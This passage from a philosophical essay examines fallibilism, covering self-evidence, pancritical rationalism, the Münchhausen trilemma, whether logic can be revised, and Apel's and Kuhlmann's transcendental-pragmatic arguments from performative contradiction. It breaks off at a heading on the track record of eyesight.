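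A defender of self-evidence can say that Frege's axiom only seemed self-evident. But then people need a way to tell real from apparent self-evidence, and if they can make mistakes about that, self-evidence no longer protects them from error. A defender who disqualifies every failed example in this way also cannot be refuted, for much the same reason that the creationist cannot.

Even if no self-evident belief had ever turned out to be false, that record would not refute fallibilism. If one in a thousand beliefs of some kind were false, the chance of finding no mistakes among 3,000 of them would be about 5%. So finding none is good evidence that the error rate is lower than one in a thousand, but no record, however long, shows that error is impossible. No observation can refute the claim that a mistake is possible somewhere in a class of beliefs, just as none can refute the claim that there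 is a white raven somewhere.

Arguments, as well as records, can count as evidence against fallibilism. If only records could, fallibilism would be as safe as Watkins feared. Descartes's argument about "I exist" has already made the fallibilist allow one exception. She could recognize a larger class of exceptions in the same way if somebody explained why mistakes in it are impossible, including mistakes about which beliefs belong to it.

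A fallibilist would recognize an infallible belief fallibly, and that is good enough. An engineer may be right that a bridge cannot collapse under a certain load even though his calculations could have been wrong. Likewise, the fallibilist could have good but inconclusive evidence that some beliefs are infallible. If they are, fallibilism about them is false, whether or not anyone is certain of it. But she must not demand an infallible proof before she gives up fallibilism, because by her own account nobody can have one.

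A fairer condition might concern sums of two single-digit numbers. She could promise to give up fallibilism about these if somebody explained why an adult who understands them cannot get one wrong, and if a thousand tired, hurried or slightly drunk volunteers then got all of them right. Nobody could disqualify a volunteer afterwards for not having "really understood" the question. She would expect to win, since people make slips in easy sums, but she could lose, and she would have said beforehand what she would then give up.

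This tests only one class, and she could be wrong about that class and still be a fallibilist about physics or history. Unrestricted fallibilism is easier to defeat than restricted versions, because one class of exceptions is enough to refute it, and here that counts in its favour. Each exception she concedes makes the remaining theory safer and a little less informative.

### Why anyone should stay open to criticism

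Even if openness to criticism can fail a test, it may not be worth having. Rowbottom and Bueno (2009), in *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?*, imagine two people who believe the same thing with the same confidence. One will never give the belief up, while the other would reconsider it in response to criticism. Pancritical rationalists recommend being like the second person. But they deny that anything justifies a belief, so they can't say that the second person's belief is better justified, and it is not obvious what else that person has gained.

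Unlike the dogmatist, she can learn. Rowbottom and Bueno find this insufficient, because people can learn things that are false, sometimes with fatal results. Suppose she and the dogmatist are hiking and both correctly believe that a certain mushroom is poisonous, and a confident stranger tells them it is delicious. The dogmatist will be safe because he won't change his mind, but she could be persuaded to eat it.

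Their own answer is that a critical rationalist may accept that some procedures really lead people towards the truth, even if she cannot justify accepting this. She should then try to work out which sources and methods suit which subjects. They add that she is more adaptable than the dogmatist, which gives her an evolutionary advantage, other things being equal.

Flexibility alone is a weak recommendation, since it also makes people easier to mislead, as the hikers' case shows. The case for fallibilism therefore depends mostly on the claim that some procedures track the truth. Suppose a woman has 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. If criticism leads her to drop half of the false ones and one in twenty of the true ones, she keeps 76 true beliefs and 10 false ones, so about 88% of her remaining beliefs are true. If criticism leads her to drop half of each, the figure is still 80%, and she has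 lost 40 true beliefs.

So openness is a good bet for someone who probably has some false beliefs and whose critics do better than chance. A fallibilist usually accepts that she has some false beliefs, but she can judge only fallibly whether her critics do better than chance. Bartley might have objected that relying on the critics' reliability brings justification back under another name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Watkins, Alan Musgrave and Volker Gadenne among the critical rationalists who brought it back openly.

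The bet also looks different for a group. In a later book, Rowbottom argues that the crucial questions about scientific method concern groups more than individuals, and that science needs some dogmatism as well as criticism. A research team can benefit from one stubborn member who keeps defending a theory the others dropped too soon, as long as she doesn't decide what the others may criticize.

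## The Münchhausen trilemma, for justification and for criticism

Bartley stopped asking for support because he thought any attempt to support everything must fail. Philosophers have known the argument for this since antiquity, and many now call it the Münchhausen trilemma.

Suppose a tourist believes that a museum closes at five because her guidebook says so. A friend asks why she trusts the guidebook, and she answers that it was right about the cathedral. That answer depends on her memory, and he can ask about that too. In general:

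1. A belief is justified only if its holder has a reason for it, and this reason is another of her beliefs.
2. A reason justifies a belief only if the reason is itself justified.
3. So a justified belief needs a chain of reasons, which goes on for ever, returns to a belief already in the chain, or stops at a belief without a reason.
4. If the chain stops, its last belief is unjustified, and so are all the beliefs that depend on it.
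5. An endless chain justifies nothing, because nobody can complete it.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing, because it takes for granted what it was supposed to support.
7. So no belief is justified.

Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 are premises, and the others follow from them. "Chain" is a simplification, because a belief often rests on several others and the reasons branch, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*. If every belief needed two more, there would be 1,024 of them ten levels down. Havlík also thinks that a circle is a regress that bends back on itself, which would leave a dilemma between going on and stopping. Someone with finitely many beliefs can go on only in a circle, because if each belief has its reason among the others, she must eventually come back to one she has already used.

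### From Agrippa to Albert

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes" that lead people to suspend judgement. Another ancient author credits them to a sceptic called Agrippa. Three of them make up the trilemma: infinite regress, circular reasoning, and hypothesis (assuming something without proof). The mode of discrepancy explains why anyone would start asking for reasons. Ordinary people and philosophers disagree endlessly, so nobody can take her own side for granted. The remaining mode, relativity, adds little, and some scholars would leave it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), sceptics of his school were skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument. They used this skill to question whether belief is rational, whereas modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible.

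Popper took his version of the trilemma from Jakob Friedrich Fries, a German philosopher of the early nineteenth century. In Havlík's account, Fries thought that scientists have to justify their statements if they don't want to accept them dogmatically. But if only statements can justify statements, this leads to an infinite regress. Fries therefore let sense experience justify statements as well, which Popper called psychologism. The three options are thus dogmatism, infinite regress and psychologism, which was Fries's own solution. Circular justification is not one of them.

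Popper accepted a little of all three. On his view, scientists test theories against "basic statements", which report that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time. They accept these statements without proof, which is a kind of dogmatism. They could always test them further, which would be a regress, and they accept them because of what they perceive, which is a kind of psychologism. Popper considered all this harmless because "we do not attempt to justify basic statements by these experiences", as the Friesian School's *Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)* quotes him. According to the same page, Popper misread Fries, who did not rely on a subjective feeling of certainty.

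On Popper's view, seeing a black swan causes a biologist to accept "there is a black swan here" but gives her no reason to. It is then unclear why she should trust this statement more than one that a knock on the head caused her to accept. Popper could reply that other people can look for the swan, but their checks end in perceptions too.

Hans Albert, a German follower of Popper, gave the trilemma its present form in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). He named it after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own pigtail. In Albert's version, people who want to justify everything can choose between a regress they cannot carry out, a logical circle, and breaking off at some arbitrary point. He regarded Fries's appeal to experience as another way of breaking off.

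Albert's main target was certainty. In a preface reprinted in the Czech edition of his book, *Traktát o kritickém rozumu*, Albert (2022) complains that philosophers since Aristotle have confused the problem of truth with the problem of certainty. He advised pursuing truth and giving up certainty. Wieczorek, in *Why Should We Think Critically?*, compares him with the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who also thought rationalists could never reach ultimate certainty but believed culture would be poorer if people stopped trying.

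Siebel, an early reviewer, noticed in *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* that Albert's principle of justification demands a *perfect* justification for every scientific statement, not just a sufficient one. A guidebook does not guarantee that the museum closes at five, but it may still be a good reason to think so, and an argument against perfect justification does not show otherwise. So the trilemma supports fallibilism better than it supports Popper's more radical view that nobody can justify anything. Even as an argument against certainty it has a gap, because a follower of Descartes can stop at "I exist", which hardly seems arbitrary.

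### Which premise to deny

Foundationalists deny step 1 because they think some beliefs are justified without depending on other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the belief that Caesar was assassinated as an example of an ordinary belief that does depend on others, in this case beliefs about the contents and reliability of certain historical texts. By contrast, a man with a headache does not seem to infer from anything that he has one.

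A critic can ask why the chain may stop at headaches and not at guidebooks. If the foundationalist answers that people are rarely wrong about their headaches, she has given a reason, and the chain seems to continue. But the man's belief can be justified even if he can't show that it is. His headache is enough to justify it, though a philosopher defending the belief may need the fact that people are rarely wrong about their headaches. This reply doesn't require the man's belief to be infallible, so a fallibilist can be a foundationalist.

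Coherentists deny step 6, or at least the assumption behind it that support runs along a line. They think beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose members support one another, as when a fingerprint, a train ticket and a neighbour's story all point to the same suspect. The usual objection is that a system can be coherent and false, like the plot of a good detective novel. Siebel's own solution to the trilemma was of this kind. He thought that nobody can justify a claim in isolation and that a justification potentially takes in the whole of experience. He acknowledged that this comes close to Albert's circle.

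Infinitists deny step 5. They require only that a further reason be available whenever somebody asks for one, not that anyone recite an endless chain of reasons. But endless chains are easy to construct. Someone could argue that there is at least one unicorn because there are at least two, that there are at least two because there are at least three, and so on. Every step is valid, yet the chain gives no reason to believe in unicorns. An infinitist needs a condition that excludes such chains, and it is hard to state one without appealing to something outside the chain, such as experience.

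Step 1 seems the easiest premise to give up for a fallibilist like Peirce, who thinks evidence can support a belief without proving it. Popper, Bartley and Albert instead keep the premises and accept that no belief is justified, because they think a belief can be rational without being justified.

### The trilemma turned on itself

If no belief is justified, then nobody is justified in believing step 7. Grayling similarly calls the claim that people know nothing trivially self-defeating, because if it is true, they don't know that either. The claim could still be true without anyone knowing it. But someone who asserts step 7 and thinks her listeners ought to believe it owes them a reason, and by her own account she has no justified reason to give.

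Grayling thinks it is a mistake to treat scepticism as a thesis about human ignorance. A sceptic can instead use the trilemma as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that derives something an opponent rejects from the opponent's own assumptions. Suppose a rationalist accepts steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 and also holds that many of her beliefs are justified. The sceptic shows her that these views are inconsistent. He doesn't have to believe the premises or justify them, because they are hers.

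Used this way, the argument establishes less than step 7. The rationalist has to change something, but she can choose what, and a foundationalist will tell her to drop step 1. If the sceptic insists that she keep all four premises, he is asserting them himself, and she can ask him to justify them. The trilemma can therefore show that nobody can meet a certain standard of justification, but not, by that same standard, that justification is impossible.

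According to Havlík, Albert demoted the principle of justification from a dogma to a hypothesis and compared it with a rival hypothesis, the principle of critical examination. For this comparison, the trilemma only has to be a serious objection to the principle of justification. The principle of critical examination must also not face an equally serious objection, and it is less obvious that this condition is met.

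Floridi (1994), in *The Problem of the Justification of a Theory of Knowledge*, applies the same argument to theories of knowledge. A theory of knowledge is supposed to pick out the good beliefs. To do this a philosopher needs a criterion, and somebody can ask whether the criterion is itself good. If she assumes it is, she begs the question. If she uses a second criterion to justify it, she will need a third to justify the second, and so on. She might instead accept the criterion provisionally, complete her theory and then use the theory to show that the criterion was right. Floridi considers this circular as well, because a perfectly coherent theory could still be completely wrong about knowledge.

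Fallibilists also accept their own theory provisionally. Floridi's objection would apply to a fallibilist who claimed that her finished theory proved its own starting point. If she claims only that she has not yet found a reason to give the theory up, she avoids the circle, but she offers only weak support for the theory.

### Stopping without a dogma

Albert's principle of critical examination is to treat a claim as an attempt to solve a problem, and to look for alternatives and compare them. As Siebel summarises it, searching for alternatives is always worthwhile because nobody can be sure that a given theory is true. A proposed solution can always meet resistance from reality and other people, and may prove itself or fail.

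Albert applied this to morality too. He wanted people to treat even their ultimate values as hypotheses. Facts can count against a value through what he called bridge principles, such as "ought implies can". For example, if a hospital's code requires doctors to save every patient, medical research can show that nobody can obey it.

People who examine claims still have to stop somewhere. Suppose a pathologist estimates a time of death from body temperature and takes for granted that her thermometer works. If she has never checked it, her belief may count as an arbitrary stopping point by the trilemma's standard. But if a lawyer points out that somebody dropped the thermometer that morning, she can test it, and she would be dogmatic only if she refused. Step 4 applies to her equally whether or not she refuses, because it concerns only whether she has a further reason now.

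Until the lawyer speaks up, Peirce could say that she has good but inconclusive evidence, since most thermometers work. Albert cannot say this if he rejects all justification. He could say that her assumption has survived examination so far, but if nobody has examined the thermometer, the assumption that it reads two degrees too low has survived just as well. Peirce's explanation seems much more natural. In either case, she can accept a stopping point that has no conclusive support, because she is willing to move it.

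Siebel raised a different objection. Examining something requires a standard fixed beforehand. Albert mentions several, including explanatory power. If he adopts one, people can ask him to justify it, and the trilemma starts again. If he refuses to give reasons, Siebel thought, his choice is arbitrary. Albert can answer that he has given up the principle that a standard needs a justification before anyone may use it. He can rely on explanatory power now and let somebody criticize it later, though that critic will also need a standard.

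### The trilemma for criticism

This gives us a second trilemma:

1. Every criticism relies on premises, standards and rules of inference.
2. People can criticize these only by means of a further criticism, which relies on something in its turn.
3. So criticism goes on for ever, at some point relies on the very thing it attacks, or stops at something uncriticized.

Cíntora begins his article with the philosopher Alan Musgrave's version of the trilemma. According to Musgrave, a theory of rationality is either acceptable by its own standard, which is circular, or acceptable by some other standard, which leads to a regress or another circle, or not rationally acceptable at all.

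An endless series is a much smaller problem for criticism than for justification. For a justificationist, no belief in the series is justified until the series ends, but a criticism can be useful immediately. For example, astronomers can use their reports about Mars against a theory before anyone has checked the telescope.

Circularity also does less harm in criticism than in justification, as Miller (2007) explains in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*. We learn nothing from an argument for a claim if the argument assumes that claim. But a critic may assume the claim she is arguing against, because she is trying to show that it leads to problems. For example, a relativist may rely on a realist's doctrines to refute them.

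That leaves the uncriticized stopping point. Taliga replies, in a passage that Cíntora quotes, that every criticism does involve something that is uncriticized at present, but that people can criticize any such thing in the future. To find something that is permanently beyond criticism, we would need the second of these claims, and it does not follow from the first:

- Every criticism leaves something uncriticized.
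- There is something that every criticism leaves uncriticized.

Let U(c, s) mean that criticism c leaves statement s uncriticized. If every criticism leaves some statement uncriticized, ∀c ∃s U(c, s), it doesn't follow that every criticism leaves the same statement uncriticized, ∃s ∀c U(c, s). Similarly, every meeting of a committee may have an absent member, although no member misses every meeting. So a critic needs only premises that are not now in dispute.

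A reader calling himself Platonist Geometer, commenting on *A Pancritical Paradox?*, was unconvinced by answers of this kind. He wrote that critics either follow a standard, which then serves as a foundation, or criticize arbitrarily, which produces no knowledge. Premises that both sides accept seem to be a third possibility, because they can serve as a foundation for one discussion and be criticized in the next.

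His worry about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Two flat-earthers can agree on their premises and use them to criticize a good map. If a critic's premise conflicts with a theory, the theory's defender can always dispute the premise. Somebody then has to judge whether the premise or the theory is more doubtful, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking how well each is supported. Taliga's reply does not help with this, because it explains only how people can criticize anything without starting from a dogma.

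### Whether logic can be revised

Taliga's reply may also fail for logic. If every criticism uses the same few rules of inference, then no criticism can test those rules without assuming them.

Bartley thought that logic had this special position. His argument, which Lee Kelly quotes in *A Pancritical Paradox?*, goes roughly like this:

1. To test a set of beliefs, people deduce a consequence from it and find out whether the consequence is true.
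2. If the consequence is false, they conclude that at least one of the beliefs is false.
3. Both steps rely on logic, which carries truth from premises to conclusions and falsity back from conclusions to premises.
4. So people who had abandoned logic could not learn anything from a test.
5. So logic "cannot be part of the totality that is brought under test".

Quine had argued in 1951 that no belief is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. On his view, people test their beliefs together, and when a prediction fails they can in principle give up any of them. His example was the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or has a true negation. Some had proposed dropping this law to simplify quantum mechanics.

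The two views conflict less than they seem to. Bartley's argument shows that a test cannot lead people to give up the whole of logic, but Quine needs only the claim that they could give up any particular law. A physicist could give up excluded middle, for example, and carry on testing, because nobody needs it to infer from a failed prediction that something in the theory is wrong. The two views do conflict over the rules that people use in every test, above all the rule that a false consequence counts against the premises.

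According to Miller, people can criticize rules of inference by looking for counterexamples. He discusses a fallacious rule that lets us infer A from "if A, then C" and C. Someone who thinks that the Amazon is the greatest river in every respect might accept that if it is not the longest river, then it carries the most water anyway. She also accepts that it carries the most water. The rule then lets her infer that it is not the longest river, which she denies. She can see that the rule fails by comparing it with her opinions, without using that rule or any other.

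A critic can even use a bad rule against itself. Suppose a rule says that any statement follows from any other. "Grass is green" is true, and the rule lets us infer from it that "grass is green" is false. The inference from "grass is green" to itself then has a true premise and a false conclusion, so the rule does not preserve truth. As Miller admits, this shows only that *if* the rule is valid, it is invalid. To conclude that it is invalid, we need the rule of indirect proof, and Miller left that problem for another occasion. The problem is most awkward when the critic is attacking indirect proof itself.

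Miller was replying to Jonas Nilsson, another critical rationalist, who had suggested that critics could often reconstruct their argument without the disputed rule. Miller prefers to keep the disputed rule and remove as many of the others as possible, to leave less doubt about which rule is to blame. Either method lets people examine one rule at a time. Havlík favours Nilsson's wider theory that people can rationally revise their standards of inquiry without relying on any permanent ones. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nickles's comparison with a man in a swamp, who cannot lift himself out by his own belt but can do so with a pulley.

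### The value of argument

Cíntora thinks that something permanent still remains. He allows that people can criticize a minimal logic, which includes the principle of non-contradiction, but thinks they cannot succeed, because they have to assume it. He holds the same about the value of argument and evidence, since someone who argues that argument is worthless is relying on argument.

Cíntora defines a dogma as something people accept although it has no non-circular justification or criticism. By this definition, the value of argument is a dogma. Bartley called it an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument, which Cíntora regards as a more flattering name for what Popper openly called faith. He suggests that the choice between the two may be a matter of taste.

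If Miller is right about *reductio* arguments, a criticism can be circular in this way and still succeed. Suppose court records showed that the longer juries discuss a case, the more often they convict innocent people. By their own standards, people who value argument and evidence should take this seriously and trust discussion less, at least in jury rooms. That would be a successful criticism of the value of argument, even though it relied on argument throughout.

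Such a criticism probably has a limit. An argument that no argument has any value would, by its own conclusion, have no value either, so it probably could not give anyone a reason to accept that conclusion. Cíntora may therefore be right about one very weak belief, that some arguments have some value. But calling this belief a dogma puts it in the same class as the creationist's belief in Genesis, although people can easily argue without assuming Genesis.

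This weak belief could be false even if nobody can be argued out of it. If arguments were worthless, people who trusted them would be wrong but could not discover it by arguing. Cíntora's conclusion is therefore a problem for Bartley, at least if "open to criticism" means that a criticism could succeed. It is not a problem for fallibilists, because they claim only that people could be wrong, not that they could always find out.

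## Whether asserting fallibilism presupposes something certain

If people cannot argue against the value of argument without relying on it, perhaps their belief in it is certain. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, an opponent of Albert's, based a theory called transcendental pragmatics on this idea. "Transcendental" is Kant's word for an inquiry into what makes something possible, and Apel asked what makes arguing possible. The theory was influential in Germany from the 1970s to the 1990s but now gets little attention, according to Yoshime's (2025) obituary of Apel's closest follower, Wolfgang Kuhlmann, *ヴォルフガング・クールマンの訃報に寄せて*.

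### Apel's limit to fallibilism

Apel (1975), in *El problema de la fundamentación última filosófica*, agreed with Albert about a good deal. He did not think that a belief is true because it seems evident to somebody, and he accepted that only critical discussion can settle what is valid for everyone. But he asked what people have to accept before they can have such a discussion. His argument goes roughly like this:

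1. Whoever argues, even for fallibilism, already accepts that claims can be true, that reasons count and that other people may object.
2. Anyone who argues against one of these presuppositions relies on it while doing so.
3. So nobody can deny them without a performative contradiction, a clash between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it presupposes.
4. So they are certain, and fallibilism does not apply to them.

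On this view, fallibilism may be true of physics, history and most of philosophy, but not of the rules of the discussion in which fallibilists defend it.

A person could escape the argument by refusing to argue. Apel quotes Aristotle, who thought that we can refute someone who denies the principle of non-contradiction only if he says something, and that a man who won't argue is much like a plant. But Apel's school holds that nobody can really opt out, because all people always take part in asserting things and giving reasons, according to Tschentscher's *Kantische Letztbegründung* (2001). Jürgen Habermas, the best-known philosopher to use the idea of a performative contradiction, did not follow Apel in drawing certainty from it, according to Kettner's *Apel, Karl-Otto* (2001).

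Apel called a claim "ultimately grounded" if it passes a test with two parts, which Rähme quotes in *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten*:

- Nobody can dispute the claim without a performative contradiction.
- Nobody can deduce the claim without begging the question.

In the Münchhausen trilemma, a circular justification fails, but Apel treats circularity as a sign that people have reached something basic. He thinks that basic claims have only circular proofs because nobody can dispute them, so Rähme considers the circularity requirement in Apel's test redundant. The test is also very close to Cíntora's definition of a dogma, which likewise rules out any non-circular justification. Apel and Cíntora might pick out the same beliefs and disagree only about whether it is good to have them.

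Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Someone who prays presupposes that somebody is listening, but that does not mean anybody is. Likewise, even if everyone who argues has to *accept* that reasons count, that does not make it true. Apel needs stronger presuppositions, ones that must *be* true if anyone is arguing at all.

### Kuhlmann's charges

Kuhlmann alleged two contradictions in the principle that all positions are fallible. Kudaka (2003), in *Ist das Fallibilismusprinzip widersprüchlich?*, examined both and concluded that the principle is "by no means contradictory".

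Kuhlmann was not persuaded. Kuhlmann (2011), in *Ein Plädoyer für die Transzendentalpragmatik*, accepts that all substantial scientific claims are fallible and attacks only "radical" fallibilism, the view that people have nothing but conjectures anywhere. One of his objections concerns correction:

1. A conjecture is something that people can correct.
2. To correct it, they must know, and not merely conjecture, what would count as an improvement.
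3. In any inquiry, this requires knowing what truth is.
4. So if people had only conjectures about what truth is, they could not correct those or any others.
5. So they would not really have conjectures at all, and would be strolling aimlessly through philosophy and science.

Step 2 seems too strong. Astronomers used to measure time by the Earth's rotation and correct their clocks against it. When better clocks showed that the rotation is slightly irregular, people changed the standard. Kuhlmann could reply that the astronomers knew all along what good timekeeping was. Perhaps they did, but most fallibilists think that people know many things on inconclusive grounds. Kuhlmann's "knowledge in the strict sense" must be safe from every possible doubt, and nobody needed knowledge of that kind to improve the clocks.

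The objection has more force against Popper and Albert than against Peirce. If nobody has any reason to prefer one idea of improvement to another, it is hard to see how anyone could aim at improvement. Even so, people may need to know very little about truth. Wandschneider defends ultimate grounding in *Ultimate-Grounding Under the Condition of Finite Knowledge*, but he thinks it is enough to know that whoever states something claims it is true, whatever else truth may turn out to be.

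Kuhlmann's other objection relies on what Apel called the principle of self-inclusion, the principle that people can sensibly hold only what they can assert, from their own standpoint, without contradicting themselves. Kuhlmann thinks that almost all the important philosophers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries broke this rule, including Nietzsche, who described truth as a lie that people need to survive. Kuhlmann thinks that radical fallibilists break it too, since they could not meaningfully put forward their main thesis if it were true. The rule is reasonable, and Popper used something like it against uncritical rationalism. But whether fallibilists break it depends on what they commit themselves to when they assert something.

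### Testing the charge

Rähme's definition lets us check this. A speaker's attempt to assert something, p, is performatively inconsistent if it meets two conditions:

- p is consistent taken by itself.
- "The speaker asserts that p" and p cannot both be true, given the conceptual truths about asserting.

The sentence "I never assert anything" is consistent, because a hermit might go through life without asserting anything. But if she asserts it, it follows by logic alone that the sentence is false, because she has then asserted something.

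Trying to assert "I never claim that anything is true" is also performatively inconsistent, but showing this requires the extra premise that whoever asserts something claims that it is true. In Rähme's weak sense of the term, a speaker claims truth if her utterance is incorrect whenever what she says is false.

If Wandschneider's example "truth is impossible" means that no statement is true, it refutes itself whether or not anybody asserts it, because if it were true, there would be a true statement. In any case, fallibilists do not say that truth is impossible.

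What they say is more like this:

F: All assertions, this one included, are fallible.

As before, an assertion is "fallible" if the speaker could have gone wrong on the question. Suppose Clara asserts F, and F is true. Then her assertion is both correct and fallible. An assertion can be both, so we have found no contradiction.

Asserting fallibilism is self-defeating only if we assume that a speaker claims certainty as well as truth, so that her assertion is incorrect whenever she could have been wrong. If fallibilism is true, she could have been wrong in asserting it, so her assertion is incorrect. If fallibilism is false, her assertion is incorrect because she has said something false. On this assumption, then, she can never assert fallibilism correctly. Wandschneider seems to rely on such an assumption when he argues that the denial of absolute knowledge "itself claims to be absolute knowledge".

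Even this does not make her attempt performatively inconsistent by Rähme's definition. An incorrect assertion is still an assertion, and F could still be true while Clara asserts it. Her attempt would be inconsistent only if a person who could be wrong about a claim could not assert it. But then nobody could assert a falsehood, and people do, for example when they tell a stranger the wrong bus time.

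The way people talk suggests that they usually don't claim certainty when they assert something. "The shop closes at six, but I could be wrong" is an ordinary remark, whereas "The shop closes at six, but it doesn't" is not. A critic could point out that "The shop closes at six, but maybe it doesn't" also sounds odd, but that may be because "maybe" suggests that the speaker has a particular doubt in mind, perhaps about holiday hours. A fallibilist says only that error is possible, and she can say that even about shops whose hours she has no reason to doubt. If asserting something did claim certainty, most everyday assertions would be incorrect, even when they were true and the speaker had excellent evidence for them.

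### From a failed assertion to a falsehood

Suppose that the attempt to assert F did fail. Apel would still have some way to go, because his position combines three claims, which Rähme separates:

1. An attempt to assert something fails if it is performatively inconsistent, so the speaker has not asserted anything.
2. What she tried to assert is false.
3. The failure shows infallibly that it is false.

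Moore's sentence, "It is raining and I do not believe it", shows that we cannot infer that a sentence is false just because an attempt to assert it fails. A man who tries to assert Moore's sentence fails, or at least baffles his listeners, but it may still be true. He might be in a windowless room, trusting yesterday's forecast of sunshine, while it is raining outside. His wife could say, "It is raining and he doesn't believe it", without sounding strange.

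Rähme leaves open whether Moore's sentence is performatively inconsistent or fails in some other way. It meets his definition of performative inconsistency only if nobody can assert what they do not believe, and liars seem to do that. But if it does meet the definition, Apel's general rule is wrong.

"I never assert anything" has an even stranger result. Suppose a speaker tries to assert it, fails, and never tries to assert anything else. Then she never asserts anything, so what she tried to say is true.

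So Apel needs a further premise, that people can assert any truth. Rähme shows that this is not always true, using an argument that goes back to the logicians Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch. Suppose that there was an even number of pigeons on a certain cathedral roof at noon one day in 1720, and that nobody ever asserts that there was. Both claims could be true, but nobody could truly assert both, because asserting the first would make the second false.

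Rähme therefore looks at a smaller class of cases. "I never claim that anything is true" causes trouble only for the person who says it, since somebody else can say it about her. He calls such inconsistencies local. "Nobody ever claims that anything is true" causes trouble for every speaker, because it conflicts with anyone's asserting anything at all, and he calls this kind global. He thinks that only global inconsistency can show that something is false, and then only with the help of another premise:

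1. The attempt to assert p is globally inconsistent.
2. So nobody can assert p.
3. If p were true, somebody could assert it.
4. So p is false.

Step 3 is the extra premise, and Rähme thinks it needs a separate defense for each p. But a shorter argument seems to work without it. A globally inconsistent p conflicts with anyone's asserting anything, and people do assert things, so p is false.

This is a good argument, but it does not show that p *had* to be false, since in a universe without life nobody would ever claim that anything was true. Kudaka (2024), in *超越論的語用論における「究極的根拠付け」の意味と「仮想的討議」の承認*, nevertheless defends the view that Apel's method proves necessary truths. He supposes that somebody argues that the rules of argument are false. She can argue only if the rules hold, which contradicts her claim, so the rules are not false. He adds that every possible attempt to dispute the rules fails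 in the same way, and concludes that they could not be false.

He has supposed both that the rules are false and that somebody is arguing. The contradiction shows only that these cannot both be true, so it doesn't establish that the rules hold when nobody is arguing. The principle of non-contradiction presumably holds then too, but we need some other reason to think so.

Kudaka was answering Michihito Yoshime, who draws a much weaker conclusion from Apel's method, that an opponent can never manage to assert that the rules do not apply to her. Kudaka rightly objects that this does not settle whether the rules are false. But Moore's sentence suggests that a failed assertion, by itself, does not settle this either.

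### Being wrong about what arguing presupposes

Even a proof that the rules of argument are necessary would not make anyone infallible about them. Gava argues in *Can Transcendental Philosophy Endorse Fallibilism?* that people can in principle doubt a necessary truth, even one knowable without experience, but not something they know infallibly. The theorem with the faulty two-hundred-page proof may have been a necessary truth that people could still doubt.

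According to Apel, Albert held that people can doubt any premise, and that all certainties are home-made because anyone can produce one by protecting a conviction from criticism. Albert replies to the argument from presuppositions that people can make mistakes when they identify presuppositions. Kant's search for the conditions of experience illustrates the risk, because he privileged Newtonian physics and Euclidean geometry, and physicists later found that neither describes the world exactly.

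Apel would probably answer that Albert's objection is itself an argument. Albert claims that it is true and gives a reason for it, so he relies on the presuppositions that he says people might have got wrong. This shows that he accepts them, but not that he couldn't be mistaken about them, and he can consistently say that he accepts them fallibly.

Kuhlmann has a better answer. He grants that if people knew what asserting involves only from linguistics or philosophy, the fallibilist would be right, since such theories are fallible. But he thinks speakers also have "action knowledge", the knowledge of what they are doing that they need in order to do it. An utterance is an assertion only if the speaker takes it to be one, and Kuhlmann finds it hard to see how she could be wrong about what she is doing.

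Kuhlmann uses this to defend the principle of non-contradiction. Suppose somebody says that the principle does not hold. To ask whether that is true, we must already have understood the speaker as ruling out that it does hold. If the speaker did not mean to rule that out, they have not said anything definite, and there is nothing to ask about. Kuhlmann thinks we can see this just by understanding the question, without any theory of assertion. He admits that the usual version of the argument begs the question, because it is no use pointing out a contradiction to someone who doubts that contradictions matter.

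Action knowledge may well protect the belief "I am asserting something" from error. A woman who tells her neighbour that the bus leaves at nine can hardly be wrong that she is asserting something. This belief would be another exception to fallibilism, like "I exist", and just as little follows from it. But Apel and Kuhlmann ask what asserting requires, and people can do something well without being able to say what it requires. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few could state the rule, and those who tried would often get it wrong.

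Kuhlmann sees this difficulty. He says that much of what arguers know is a half-conscious skill that nobody has put into words, and that putting it into words risks bringing fallible theories back. He answers that people can argue only if they can tell when they have won or lost, so the rules cannot greatly surprise them. But people who can usually tell who has won an argument can still sometimes be badly surprised, as Frege was by his axiom about sets.

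Kudaka (2011), in *In welchem Sinne ist die transzendentalpragmatische Begründung „letzt“?*, also thinks that Apel's method gives less security when people apply it to particular rules. Kudaka separates the general procedure from its results. Under the procedure, anything that nobody can dispute without a performative contradiction counts as ultimately grounded, but this doesn't establish whether any such rules exist or which ones they are. For particular rules, Kudaka claims only "relative" ultimate grounding, which means that they withstand every objection that people in the actual world can anticipate. Kuhlmann had asked for protection against objections that nobody can yet anticipate. Those are the objections that fallibilists worry about, so a fallibilist could accept relative grounding without changing her mind about anything.

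Rähme tried to defend ultimate grounding in his early work but no longer finds his reasons convincing. He now treats arguments from performative inconsistency as ordinary deductive arguments whose premises can be wrong. Some of these premises are claims about what asserting is, and reasonable people disagree about them. But he points out that a philosophical argument can be good without being infallible.

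This seems the right way to treat them, and when they are treated this way, some of Apel's presuppositions are much more secure than others. The premise that whoever asserts something claims truth is hard to doubt, and it is enough to refute somebody who says that nobody ever claims truth. The premise that others may object is less obvious, since a castaway can write assertions in a diary that nobody will ever read. Kuhlmann goes further and bases an ethics on the claim that whoever tries to convince others has already recognised all people as rational, free and equal. But an Athenian slave-owner could argue about geometry with his friends without apparently recognising this. Kuhlmann would say that the man had recognised it without noticing. He may be right, but we cannot find that out just by watching the man argue, or by arguing ourselves. We need a theory of what arguing commits people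 to, and that theory could be wrong.

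## Using a method to show that the method is reliable

Much of the evidence for fallibilism consists of optical illusions and lapses of memory. People discovered these by looking again and by remembering what had really happened, so they used their eyes and memories to find out how far they could trust them. This is reflexive justification, in which a source or theory supports itself.

### The track record of eyesight

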